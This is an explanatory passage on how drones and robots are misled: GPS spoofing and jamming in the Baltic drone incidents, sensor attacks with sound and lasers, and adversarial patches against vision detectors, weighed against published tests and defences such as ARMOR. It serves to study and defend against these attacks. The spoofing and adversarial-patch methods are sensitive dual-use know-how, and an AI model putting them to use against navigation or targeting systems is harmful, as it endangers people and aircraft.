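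Spoofing means sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as real. In the Texas method, the false signals at first match the real ones almost exactly, so the reported position doesn't change. The attacker then makes them slightly stronger and, once the receiver starts following them, gradually shifts their timing. A cruder attack skips the matching and overpowers the real signals. This may cause a visible jump in position, but it can still confuse an autopilot.

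Jamming is easier to notice than spoofing because the receiver loses its position. As *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) explains, the navigation system can then switch to another method. A spoofed receiver still has strong signals and a plausible position, so nothing prompts the switch. If the reported position is 1 km too far east, the autopilot flies the drone 1 km too far west, while its log shows a straight course.

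### Ukrainian drones over NATO territory

In the spring of 2026, Ukrainian attack drones aimed at Russia's Baltic ports began coming down in neighbouring countries. OSW's *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026) reports that one crashed in Lithuania on 23 March. Two days later another fell in Latvia, and a third hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant in Estonia. A drone exploded at a Latvian oil depot on 7 May, and on 19 May a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot one down over Estonia. The next day, Lithuanian members of parliament had to take shelter as a drone approached Vilnius.

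Livingstone (2026), in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO*, reports Lithuania's account that Russia was using false GPS signals to steer Ukrainian drones into NATO airspace. Darius Kuliesius, deputy head of Lithuania's communications regulator, said that Russia had increased its spoofing antennas in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland, from three in early 2025 to 36, and that they could reach 450 km. Reuters' *Russia can falsify GPS signals deep into Europe, Lithuania says* (2026) notes that he did not explain how the range was measured.

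The range probably applies to airliners. GPS frequencies travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth limits how far a transmitter on the ground can reach. If *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the antenna and the aircraft in metres, the limit in kilometres is about

*d* = 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂)

An antenna 50 metres up can reach an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 440 km away, but it can reach a drone at 100 metres from only 70 km. Auvere, in north-eastern Estonia, is nearly 600 km from Kaliningrad. If false signals diverted the drones that reached north-eastern Estonia, the signals must have come from somewhere closer than Kaliningrad.

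Ships continually broadcast positions they get from satellite navigation, and these reports provide some evidence of where this navigation is spoofed. In *SeaSpoofFinder*, Winkel, Willems and colleagues (2026) searched the reports for cases in which at least two ships in the same area appeared to jump to almost the same distant point. They often found such jumps around Kaliningrad and St Petersburg from mid-December 2025 to early February 2026. Near St Petersburg, several ships appeared to move about 50 km north or south. Around Kaliningrad, many appeared to sail in the same smooth circles.

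This is strong evidence of false signals, since several ships are unlikely to develop the same fault at once. It can't show who sent them, and the method also flagged ships near Amsterdam, probably because of faulty data. The pattern looks more like a barrier that gives every receiver in the area the same few wrong positions than an attempt to steer particular vessels. A drone that flew into it might turn sharply to correct a nonexistent 50 km error and cross a border, even though no one had aimed it there.

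### Accident or intention

Ukraine says Russia diverted the drones deliberately. Its foreign minister said on 31 March that Ukraine had intelligence to prove it (The Kyiv Independent, 2026, *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says*), and a ministry spokesman repeated this in May. Russia denies interfering with GPS in Europe. Its foreign ministry's spokeswoman asked for "at least some evidence" (Antonov, 2026, *Russia says Europe should show proof of claims about jamming GPS signals*).

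A Finnish investigation of four Ukrainian drones, all carrying explosives, that authorities found in Finland in March and April reached a different conclusion from Ukraine's. *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace* (Lehto, 2026) reports that the investigators blamed strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather. They did not mention false signals. If a drone loses its position and keeps to a compass heading in a crosswind of 10 metres per second, the wind alone carries it 36 km off course in an hour.

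Russia also has an obvious reason to jam satellite navigation along its own coast, which is to protect important sites from GPS-guided drones. *Satellite navigation service interferences in Finland*, from the Finnish transport and communications agency Traficom, describes how countries in conflict use jamming for this purpose and how it affects others as a side effect.

A drone's route also affects its risk of straying across a border. A senior Swedish military source quoted in Reuters' *Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) said that Ukraine deliberately flew its drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would not want to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denies this. If the source is right, a small navigation error would be enough to take a drone across the border.

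By December, 39 Ukrainian drones had entered Estonian airspace on 12 days of the year, and six had fallen in Estonia. In Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026), Defence Minister Martin Herem listed several possible causes, including route-setting mistakes and Russian interference. He also said that Ukraine had used thousands of drones against nearby targets in that time. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than 2 percent strayed into Estonia. That looks more like a side effect of jamming than routine steering by Russia, although Russia could have diverted a few on purpose.

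Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones entered the airspace of the Baltic states on the night of 10–11 November. One crossed Lithuania and Latvia before it reached Estonia, and Herem said there was no confirmed explanation. A false position or a wrong number in the flight plan could have produced that path.

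### How quickly dead reckoning drifts

A robot without satellite navigation can fall back on dead reckoning, which means working out its position from its last known one and its own movements. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, and gyroscopes measure turning. Nothing outside the robot can jam this calculation, but any error in the sensors keeps adding up. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount *a*, the error in position after a time *t* is

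error = ½ × *a* × *t*²

A constant error in measured acceleration of one thousandth of *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, is 0.0098 metres per second squared. It produces a position error of ½ × 0.0098 × 60² ≈ 18 metres after one minute and a hundred times that after ten minutes.

Gyroscope errors grow even faster. If the gyroscope drifts, the software's estimate of which way is down becomes wrong, and part of gravity is counted as forward acceleration. With a drift rate *ω* in radians per second, the position error after *t* seconds is about *g* × *ω* × *t*³ / 6. The table uses a drift of 10 degrees an hour, a plausible figure for a cheap chip.

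| Time since the last true position | Accelerometer wrong by 0.001 *g* | Gyroscope drifting 10° an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 m | 17 m |
| 5 minutes | 440 m | 2.1 km |
| 10 minutes | 1.8 km | 17 km |

Airliners carry far better gyroscopes, which keep the drift to about 2 km an hour, but a set costs more than most drones.

Dead reckoning can also expose spoofing. If the satellite position jumps 50 km in a second while the motion sensors register no such movement, the software should reject the new position. Spoofing that shifts the position slowly is harder to detect. After ten minutes of dead reckoning with the accelerometer in the table, a difference of 1 km between the two positions could come from either a false signal or sensor error.

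### Matching the ground to a map

A camera can slow the drift by measuring how the ground moves past, but the remaining error builds up. To remove it, the robot has to recognise a place on a map. Some cruise missiles have done this for decades by comparing the height of the terrain below them with a stored profile. The drone that struck the Zaporizhzhia petrol station carried terrain images for the same purpose.

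Some of the best public measurements come from a German competition that required drones to fly a 9 km course below 25 metres without satellite navigation. *Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning drone. A camera and motion sensors tracked its movement, while a laser scanner measured the shapes of nearby trees and buildings. Software compared the edges of tall objects with a public height map. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on six flights. A compass provided the direction in both cases.

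| Terrain | Length of flight | Error from tracking alone | Error with map matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m |
| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m |
| Urban and open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m |
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m |
| Urban and open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m |

Map matching kept the error to 11 metres or less on every flight. It helped most when tracking had gone badly wrong, and made the result slightly worse on the last two flights, where tracking was already good. The differences on those two flights are too small to mean much, because the team had to estimate the drone's true path by hand, with an uncertainty of up to 5 metres.

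The flights were also slow and short. The drone averaged less than 2 metres per second, and low batteries or equipment faults stopped it long before 9 km. The software had little to match over open fields. Near some structures the compass was wrong by up to 30 degrees, and when the mount that protected the motion sensors from vibration failed, the drift rose sharply. Only three of the nine teams flew more than 100 metres autonomously.

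Some of the other teams tried matching camera pictures to satellite images, but found this highly unreliable so close to the ground, where a drone sees walls and the sides of trees instead of roofs. It works better from higher up, but *SASGeo* (2026) notes that season, light and the age of the map can still make a place look different from the map. Roads, rivers and the outlines of buildings change less, so *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments* (2026) matches the geometry of buildings to maps of their footprints.

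War makes maps out of date faster than seasons do, and a shelled town may no longer match the building footprints on its map. *Localization Is Sufficient for GPS-Denied Aerial Navigation* (2026) tested navigation on outdated maps, including maps of places that had since undergone severe structural changes. Accuracy depended mainly on how distinctive the terrain was and how old the map was. Sending the drone on detours to find better landmarks didn't help.

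Repetitive terrain has a similar effect to spoofing. One field can match a dozen places on the map, and if the software picks the wrong one, nothing reveals the mistake. *SASGeo* proposes that the software should give no position when the evidence is weak, but tests the idea only on synthetic data. Some of the stray drones flew over water, such as Lake Peipus or the Gulf of Narva, where the software has almost nothing to match.

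### Better antennas and signed signals

A robot can also protect its satellite receiver with an antenna made of several elements, which combines their signals so that those from one direction cancel out. With *n* elements, it can cancel signals from up to *n* − 1 directions. The same antenna can expose spoofing, because genuine signals arrive from all over the sky, while those from a single false transmitter all come from the same direction.

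If cancelling weakens a false signal a thousandfold (an assumed figure), the transmitter's range shrinks by a factor of √1,000 ≈ 32. A transmitter that could disrupt the drone's receiver at 10 km could then do so only within about 300 metres. An enemy can respond by spreading more transmitters around the target than the drone's antenna can cancel. The 36 antennas in Kaliningrad would be less of a problem for a distant drone, because from far away they lie in nearly the same direction.

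Authenticated signals carry a digital signature that a forger can't produce without a secret key. In 2012, Shepard and colleagues reviewed the proposals to authenticate civilian GPS signals and found that they were years from use and would leave up to five minutes between checks on each satellite. A drone flying at 50 metres per second covers 15 km in five minutes. Europe's Galileo satellites began offering signed navigation data as a regular civilian service in 2025.

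A signature proves who wrote the data, but not that the signal came straight from the satellite. An attacker can record a genuine signal and resend it slightly late. The signature is still valid, but the delay changes the distance the receiver calculates. Authentication doesn't stop jamming either. A jammed robot has to return to dead reckoning, which depends on sensors that an enemy can also attack.

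### Disturbing gyroscopes with sound

A cheap gyroscope contains a tiny mass that vibrates on springs. When the robot turns, the mass swings slightly sideways, and the chip measures that movement. Like a wine glass, the mass has a resonant frequency at which even weak vibrations build up. Sound at that frequency can shake it sideways even when the robot is not turning.

In 2015 Yunmok Son and colleagues at KAIST, a South Korean university, tested whether sound could disrupt drones' gyroscopes in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*. They played sounds at 15 models of gyroscope and found that seven resonated. They then attacked two drones that had vulnerable gyroscopes. One kept flying, but the other lost control and crashed in all 20 trials because its flight software kept correcting for rotation that wasn't happening.

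The speaker was on the drone itself, so the crashes are little evidence of whether an attack would work from a distance. Sound pressure is inversely proportional to distance. A speaker 30 metres away needs 300 times the sound pressure, and 90,000 times the power, to have the same effect as one 10 cm away. Son and colleagues calculated that a very powerful source might work from about 37 metres, but a shotgun would be more effective at that range.

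Later work made the attack more precise. In 2017, researchers at the University of Michigan used sound to make a phone's accelerometer report false movements, which let them steer a toy car controlled by the phone. Foam around the sensor blocks much of the sound, and software can compare readings from two different models of gyroscope, which are unlikely to resonate at the same frequency.

### False echoes for laser scanners

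Laser rangefinders and scanners, such as the one on the competition drone, send out a pulse of light and time the echo. The distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of light, so an echo that returns after 100 nanoseconds means an object is 15 metres away. An attacker who fires a laser into the sensor at the right moment can make it detect an object that isn't there. Enough false light can also drown out the echoes from a real object, which is more dangerous because the robot may drive into it.

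Early experiments used stationary sensors at short range, mostly indoors. In 2025 researchers from the University of California, Irvine, and Keio University in Japan reported outdoor tests in which a tracking system kept a laser aimed at a moving car. They attacked from up to 110 metres away while the car drove at up to 60 km/h. Their attack hid an object from the car's scanner at least 96 percent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, too close to brake in time.

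Some newer scanners vary the pattern of their pulses and reject echoes that don't match. This makes it harder to forge a particular object, but the 2025 attack still worked against some of these scanners. On a battlefield, the main difficulty would be keeping the laser on a small sensor, since a drone weaving between trees is much harder to follow than a car on a test road.

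## Misleading machine vision, from 2013 to 2026

Sound and laser attacks disturb the sensor itself, but a robot's software can also misread a picture from a camera that is working perfectly. In December 2013 Christian Szegedy, then at Google, and colleagues reported in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that changing a picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make an image-recognition network mislabel it. One network labelled an altered picture of a school bus as an ostrich.

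Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a picture altered to mislead one network often misled another trained on different pictures, so an attacker might not need access to the robot's own model.

### Why tiny changes add up

A white-box attacker changes the picture, not the weights, to raise the error *E*. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy published a quick way to do this, the fast gradient sign method:

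*x* (new) = *x* (old) + *ε* × sign(∂*E*/∂*x*)

Here *x* is the brightness of one pixel, and *ε* is the largest change the attacker allows. The term ∂*E*/∂*x* is the rate at which the error changes as the pixel gets brighter, and the sign function keeps only its direction, +1 or −1. Every pixel therefore gets brighter or darker by the same small amount, whichever raises the error.

The effect is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

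score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *wₙxₙ*

Suppose a linear classifier labels a picture "tank" when its score is above zero. The picture has 10,000 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and the score is +0.6. An attacker changes each pixel by 0.01, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. The attacker darkens pixels with a positive weight and brightens those with a negative weight, so each change lowers the score by 0.0001. Together the changes lower the score by 1, to −0.4, and the classifier no longer labels the picture "tank".

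Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. The typical total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels:

| Pixels | Shift in score from computed changes | Typical shift from random noise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

This is why a detector can work with a grainy camera and still fail against an attack no stronger than the grain. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly when the changes to their input are small.

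Andrew Ilyas and colleagues at MIT added a second explanation in 2019. They altered pictures until a network mislabelled them, then trained a new network on the altered pictures and their wrong labels. The labels looked like nonsense to a person, yet the new network recognised ordinary pictures fairly well. The alterations must therefore have contained faint patterns that are also associated with those labels in ordinary pictures, and networks learn to use such patterns in training. Two networks trained on similar pictures tend to learn the same faint patterns, which helps explain why the same attack works on both.

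### From pixels to paper

An attacker has to change the scene in front of a drone's camera to mislead its vision, unless they can break into its computer and edit the images directly. An intruder with that access could do worse things. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues at Google made the first adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make image software miss or mislabel an object. Another team 3D-printed a turtle that software labelled as a rifle. Mistaking a harmless object for a weapon is the more alarming kind of error if the software is choosing targets.

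A patch has to work in pictures its designers have never seen, so they simulate it at many sizes, angles and brightness levels and search for the pattern that most lowers the detector's average score across all of them. They also penalise colours that a printer can't produce and details too fine for a camera to record.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how much these demands limit the attacker. They printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the printed colours were on average 46 percent less vivid than those sent to the printer. They then compared a pattern limited to the colours the printer could produce with one limited to a standard set of evenly spaced screen colours. Surprisingly, the printable pattern worked better against three of the six models that label every pixel of a scene, and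 the researchers could not find out why.

Distance is a bigger problem. In the simulation, a patch 2 metres wide contained 256 pattern elements across, but each camera pixel covered 5.6 cm of ground. Each pixel therefore averaged about seven by seven elements, and any finer detail was lost. The table shows how often the patch made one of the models miss a vehicle it had previously detected.

| Simulated view | Attack success |
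|---|---|
| From almost directly above, 19–30 m | 69% |
| From almost directly above, 30–40 m | 18% |
| From almost directly above, 40–50 m | 7% |
| From almost directly above, 50–63 m | 4% |
| 0–10° from vertical, all heights | 29% |
| 30–40° from vertical, all heights | 7% |
| 60–70° from vertical, all heights | 0% |

Light mattered less, with success ranging from 11 percent in the evening to 17 percent in the morning. The exact figures are not very reliable because they come from only three test vehicles in a computer-generated city, but success fell steeply with height and angle.

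Patches lose the most effectiveness when one pattern has to work for everything. When the researchers computed a separate printable patch for each of 24 pictures, it hid the vehicle every time and erased about a quarter of the vehicle's pixels outside the patch. A single patch meant for all vehicles and heights hid the vehicle in 42 percent of the same pictures and erased only 3 percent of the pixels outside the patch. A picture of a patch making a whole truck vanish may therefore show a patch that works only in that picture.

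### RAND's tests on small images

The most thorough attempt to judge these attacks from a military point of view is the 2022 RAND study by Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the test with radar reflectors. They imagined an American force using AI to search for a valuable enemy vehicle, and asked whether the enemy could hide it.

They first tested how much an attacker needs to know. They trained a simple network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of about 60,000 pictures (32 by 32 pixels) of ten kinds of object, such as trucks, ships and dogs. The network labelled 73 percent of new pictures correctly. They then attacked it with the fast gradient sign method. Except in the white-box case, the attacker had to build a substitute network and hope that the attack would also work on the original.

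| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| No attack | 73% |
| Everything, including the weights (white-box) | 8% |
| Training data and the network's design | 10% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Neither (black-box) | 18% |

Random guessing among ten equally common objects would be right 10 percent of the time, so the white-box attack left the network less accurate than chance. The black-box attack was nearly as damaging. Keeping only the weights secret made a difference of two percentage points, and keeping the training data and the design secret as well made a difference of ten.

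That result probably overstates what a black-box attacker could do in practice. The pictures in CIFAR-10 are very alike, so the substitute network may have closely resembled the original. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy under attack rose slightly, to 20 percent. In the experiment, the attacker could also change every pixel directly, which an attacker in the field cannot do.

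### The Jeep in the desert

For the second experiment, Zhang and colleagues took a Jeep Wrangler to a remote property with a few buildings, thick vegetation and open desert. They fixed printed patches to the Jeep, laid others along its route, and had a professional drone photographer film it from heights of up to 400 feet (120 metres). Three detectors, each trained on a different collection of aerial images, analysed the footage. The researchers had full knowledge of all three detectors, which is the best case for an attacker.

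In the digital test, the patches cut detection almost to zero on all three detectors. They were much less effective outdoors. At a height of about 100 feet (30 metres) they could still cause errors, and in one example the software marked the Jeep as two separate objects. Above that height they had no effect because the camera could no longer record the pattern clearly.

The gap between the two results reflects more than the change from screen to paper. The researchers ran the digital test on the pictures the detectors had trained on, not on the film of the Jeep. Two of the detectors had not trained on desert scenes, none had a category for Jeeps, and one often labelled the Jeep as a building even without a patch. The study illustrates the outdoor result with single frames and gives no detection rates, so it's hard to tell how strong the effect was below 100 feet.

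The 100-foot limit belongs to that camera and those patches. For an object of width *L* at distance *d*, the number of pixels across its image is

pixels = *f* × *L* / *d*

where *f* is the focal length of the lens, measured in pixels. With an *f* of 1,000 (an assumed value), a patch 1 metre wide covers 33 pixels from 30 metres away but only 8 from 120 metres. A 4-metre vehicle still covers 33 pixels at 120 metres, which may be enough to recognise it. Patches fail in this range, where the vehicle is clear and the pattern is a smudge. A lens ten times as long would move the whole range ten times further out.

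Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding something from distant surveillance aircraft would take patches the size of football fields and would work only for targets that seldom move. They did not test this, but their general point is sound because the defender chooses the lens, height and angle, and the attacker has to print the patch without knowing them.

### One detection every 3.3 seconds

The study also argues that a nearly perfect patch would not save a moving vehicle. If the patch works in 99 percent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the average time between detections is

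1 / (0.01 × 30) ≈ 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues write that this is often enough for good software to track the vehicle. According to a note at the end of the study, the figure assumes uncorrelated errors, meaning that a miss in one frame does not change the chance of a miss in the next.

In video, the angle, distance and light hardly change in the thirtieth of a second between frames, so a patch that works in one frame will nearly always work in the next. Shrestha and colleagues make the same point about their own data, and do not count repeated views of one parked vehicle as separate observations.

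The assumption makes an enormous difference. Suppose a drone films a vehicle for ten seconds, or 300 frames, and each result lasts for a certain time before the view has changed enough to give the detector a fresh chance:

| Each result lasts | Fresh chances in 10 seconds | Chance that the patch works throughout |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 300 | 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% |
| A third of a second | 30 | 0.99³⁰ ≈ 74% |
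| One second | 10 | 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% |
| All ten seconds | 1 | 99% |

In every row, the detector finds the vehicle in an average of 1 percent of frames. The detections are spread evenly across vehicles in the first row, but in the last row nearly all are of the one vehicle in a hundred that the patch fails to protect.

Scattered detections are also of limited use for tracking. A vehicle driving at 15 metres per second covers 50 metres in 3.3 seconds, and tracking software often ignores an object until it appears in several consecutive frames, because single detections are often false alarms. When detections are clustered, the software misses more vehicles completely but follows the others more easily.

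RAND's conclusion probably still holds for a surveillance drone that circles for ten minutes, because patches are sensitive to angle and distance, and the drone gets many chances to identify the target as both change. An attack drone gets few, since its final approach lasts seconds and follows a nearly straight line. However, Ukrainian drones lock on from about a kilometre away on average, and at that distance a pattern on a vehicle's roof would be a blur unless the camera had a long lens. A patch is most likely to work against a drone that searches for targets from low altitude.

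### Patches that worked outdoors

Other researchers have had more success than RAND. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues fixed printed patches to the roofs of real cars in Australia and laid patterned strips on the ground around them. They filmed a street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. Both heights are above the limit in the Jeep test.

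The patches cut the detector's scores by 25 to 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and the layout. The detector reports a car only if its score reaches a threshold. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, the patches must cut its score by more than about 44 percent to hide it. A 25 percent cut leaves a score of 0.68, so the detector still reports the car, while an 80 percent cut leaves 0.18 and hides it.

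Du and colleagues had two advantages that an enemy would rarely have. They knew everything about the detector, and they computed each patch from hundreds of photographs of the same street or car park, taken from the same height. They also did not test a random pattern outdoors for comparison. In their digital test, random patterns cut scores by 22 to 51 percent, so part of the outdoor effect may come from having a large coloured sheet on the roof.

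In 2026 Woo and Lee, in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared the layouts on the street scene:

| Layout | Cut in score, digital | Cut in score, outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Strips on three sides of the car | 85.5% | 25 to 57% |
| Patch on the roof | 72.6% | 66 to 80% |
| Strips on two sides | 67.4% | Not tested |

The layout that worked best on a computer did not work best outdoors. Unlike a roof patch, the strips do not move with the car. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work by changing the car's surroundings, and that small placement errors or a new viewing angle can spoil the effect because it depends on exact positions.

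The paper is weaker evidence than it looks because its outdoor results come from Du and colleagues. The table credits them, and all 11 scores match theirs. The digital ranking also depends on the measure. By mean average precision, which counts correct boxes and labels, the detector scored 56 percent undisturbed, 7.5 percent with the strips and 6.0 percent with the roof patch, so the roof patch was already slightly more effective in the digital test.

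Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Contextual adversarial attack against aerial detection in the physical world* that patterns placed around a target, without covering it, misled aerial detectors in real scenes, and that one pattern worked on several detectors. Such patterns would suit an army with parked aircraft or fixed guns better than one on the move.

*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a paper about defence, reports the largest outdoor effect. In the same street set-up, a printed patch on a car's roof reduced an undefended detector's average score from 0.83 to 0.01. The researchers also filmed palm-sized toy cars at speed to test whether motion blur would ruin the pattern, but the undefended detector's score still fell from 0.92 to 0.11.

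### No successes in 21 attempts

Shrestha and colleagues also tested their simulated attack with a printed patch. They stuck small-scale copies on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each model with and without the patch. A small model at close range fills as much of the picture as a full-sized vehicle seen from the air, so they could convert each distance into an equivalent altitude. In all 21 pairs of photographs at equivalent altitudes within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the patch.

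No successes in 21 attempts doesn't mean that the success rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that all 21 fail is (1 − *p*)²¹. The researchers looked for the rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) ≈ 13.3%

Higher rates are unlikely, but lower ones remain possible, including the reported simulated rate of 12.1 percent. At that rate, 21 attempts would all fail about 7 percent of the time, so the test can't show that printing ruined the attack.

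The bound may be too tight, for the same reason as RAND's 3.3-second figure. The 21 pairs came from seven camera positions. If photographs from the same position always gave the same result, there would be only seven independent attempts, and the bound would rise to about 35 percent.

The patch worked once, at the closest distance, where the equivalent altitude was below the simulated range. The researchers disclosed that they left this result out of the bound. The result fits the simulation, in which success was highest at low altitude. The researchers also warn against applying the bound to full-sized vehicles outdoors.

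Their most useful advice may be to compare every patch with an ordinary design of the same size. In simulation, the patch made one detector lose 5.1 percent of vehicles, but an ordinary design made it lose 3.4 percent, so two thirds of the patch's apparent effect came from having something on the roof.

### Would an enemy bother?

The philosopher David Danks argued in an essay for IEEE Spectrum that armies must take these attacks seriously. In civilian life, someone has to place tape on a stop sign very carefully to mislead a car, and everyday surroundings aren't designed to deceive software. An enemy, however, has "the time, energy, and ability" to deceive it well. Armies also prefer to send robots where the danger to soldiers is greatest, which is usually where the enemy has the most control over what the cameras record.

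Danks recommends keeping people involved, because a person would not mistake a turtle for a rifle. He acknowledges that surveillance produces far more data than people can check, and that a sensor that processes images on board may discard the original before anyone can look at it. A person who reviews the detector's results can reject a false target but cannot catch a vehicle hidden by the patch, because it never appears in those results.

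DARPA's *SABER* page similarly notes that researchers have mostly tested attacks under conditions far more controlled than a battlefield, and concludes that the operational risks "remain largely unknown".

RAND holds that attacks designed to hide objects are a smaller risk to the US military than the academic literature implies, because cheaper tricks usually work better. Zhang and colleagues add that they could not reproduce some published attacks and suspect that the papers show only the best examples.

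The study's direct evidence that simple tricks work better than computed attacks comes from attempts to stop software from identifying speakers in recordings of Mandarin. The software was right 82 percent of the time on the original recordings and 70 percent after a computed attack. Adding plain static reduced accuracy to 56 percent, and lowering the sampling rate reduced it to 32 percent. Turning down the volume was the only simple trick that did less than the computed attack, leaving accuracy at 75 percent. But the comparison favors the simple tricks, because the computed attack was designed for software that transcribes speech, and it worked every time against that software. The study has no such comparison for images.

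There is still a good case for RAND's view on today's battlefield. The Marines who hid under a cardboard box needed no mathematics. A net or a smoke screen works on human pilots as well as on software, whereas a bright printed pattern on an armoured vehicle may help a pilot find it. Suppose a patch lowers the chance that a self-guided drone finds the vehicle by 40 percentage points but raises the chance for a piloted one by 10 (both invented figures). If *q* is the share of drones that find their own targets, the patch is worth having when

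40 × *q* > 10 × (1 − *q*)

or when more than a fifth of the drones do so. The actual share in late 2026 is far below that.

Danks's argument may get stronger. RAND imagined distant surveillance with several sensors and a person checking the results. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia flew low, relied on cameras and had no operator. Their wreckage also contained readable recognition code, and RAND's experiment suggests that an attacker can do a lot of damage with less information than that. An army facing thousands of identical drones would have a strong reason to compute a pattern that misleads them. It could also test the pattern on captured drones, which none of the academic teams could do.

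### SABER

DARPA set up SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to replace such guesses with tests. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with four stages, each built around an experiment. It aims to build a red team, like the one that attacked the Little Bird helicopter, for AI in the field. The team is to work in realistic surroundings, attacking ground and air robots that the US military could deploy within one to three years.

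Besides patches, DARPA says the programme covers poisoned training data and the theft of models. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, wants to know how an enemy could "combine these things to cause real harm". This is more useful to ask than whether one patch fools one detector, because a patch that works a third of the time might be enough if jamming has already cut the link to the operator who would have noticed the mistake.

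DARPA's descriptions of SABER include no results. Proposals were due by 6 May 2025, so a full 24 months of work could not end before May 2027. Even then, DARPA may not publish the most useful findings, since a list of attacks that work on American robots would also help an enemy.

### What the defences cost

The best-known defence is adversarial training. At each step, a program first searches for the change *δ* to the picture that raises the error most, and then adjusts the weights to lower the error on that altered picture:

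minimise over *w* the largest *E*(*x* + *δ*, *w*)

If the search takes ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as long. The model may also become less accurate on normal pictures, because it has to give up faint patterns that are useful there but that an attacker could exploit. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 20 percent on unaltered images, and of 36 percent for one object detector. When they tried adversarial training with only a few hundred pictures of one street, it was unstable and gave bad results in every test.

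Their own method, ARMOR, avoids the search. During training it blacks out everything outside the labelled boxes, so the model learns to rely on the car rather than the road around it. It also pastes random patterns on to the cars, so the model learns to recognise cars with something on the roof. A last round of training mixes in the original pictures, because otherwise the model treats anything that isn't black as a car. The table gives average scores for cars in the street scene.

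| Detector | No patch | Digital patch computed for the undefended detector | Digital patch computed for this detector | Printed patch on a real car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Trained on pictures of this street | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

On this street, ARMOR lowered the score for ordinary cars by only 0.04. The drop was much larger for the fast toy cars, which scored 0.65 without a patch, against 0.95 for the detector with ordinary training. ARMOR had learned to rely on the look of the car itself, which motion blur changes. The strongest of several attacks designed against ARMOR brought the average down to 0.48, which is lower than the table shows and just below the usual threshold.

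The patch's effect depends on distance, so Zhang and colleagues suggest enlarging and shrinking each picture and running a separate detector on each version, since a pattern is very unlikely to work at every size. Using three versions takes about three times the computing. It also produces more false alarms if the system accepts a detection from any of them. If each detector wrongly flags 2 percent of civilian vehicles and their errors are independent, the three together flag 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9 percent, or 59 of every 1,000 civilian vehicles instead of 20.

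Adding a second kind of sensor is more reliable where a robot can carry one, because printed colours do not affect radar and have little effect on thermal cameras.

Some defences are too slow for a moving robot. Randomized smoothing runs the network on many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and combines the results. This can take thousands of runs per frame, and at an assumed 10 milliseconds per run, 1,000 runs take ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues also tried scrambling the pixels in a secret way before the network processed them, which made attacks much less effective but reduced the network's accuracy by 20 percent. They proposed training several models on separate parts of the data and swapping in a new one if the enemy stole the first. With three models, each had so little training data that accuracy under a black-box attack was only 10 to 12 percent, compared with 18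 percent for a single model trained on all the data.

Another defense is software that tries to find patches by searching for areas that look unlike the rest of the picture, then covers them up. In an example from the ARMOR tests, one of the best such programs found only one of two patches, perhaps because the patterns were smooth and a construction site on the street looked just as odd. The detector still missed the car whose patch had been covered. Patterns designed to be printed and filmed from a distance contain even less fine detail, which Shrestha and colleagues suspect would make them harder to find, though they didn't test this.

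Comparing frames over time may work better. Woo and Lee suggest looking for unnatural changes between frames, such as a car that disappears from the results and reappears as the viewing angle changes. Trees and bridges can also make cars disappear and reappear, so this check would raise false alarms of its own.

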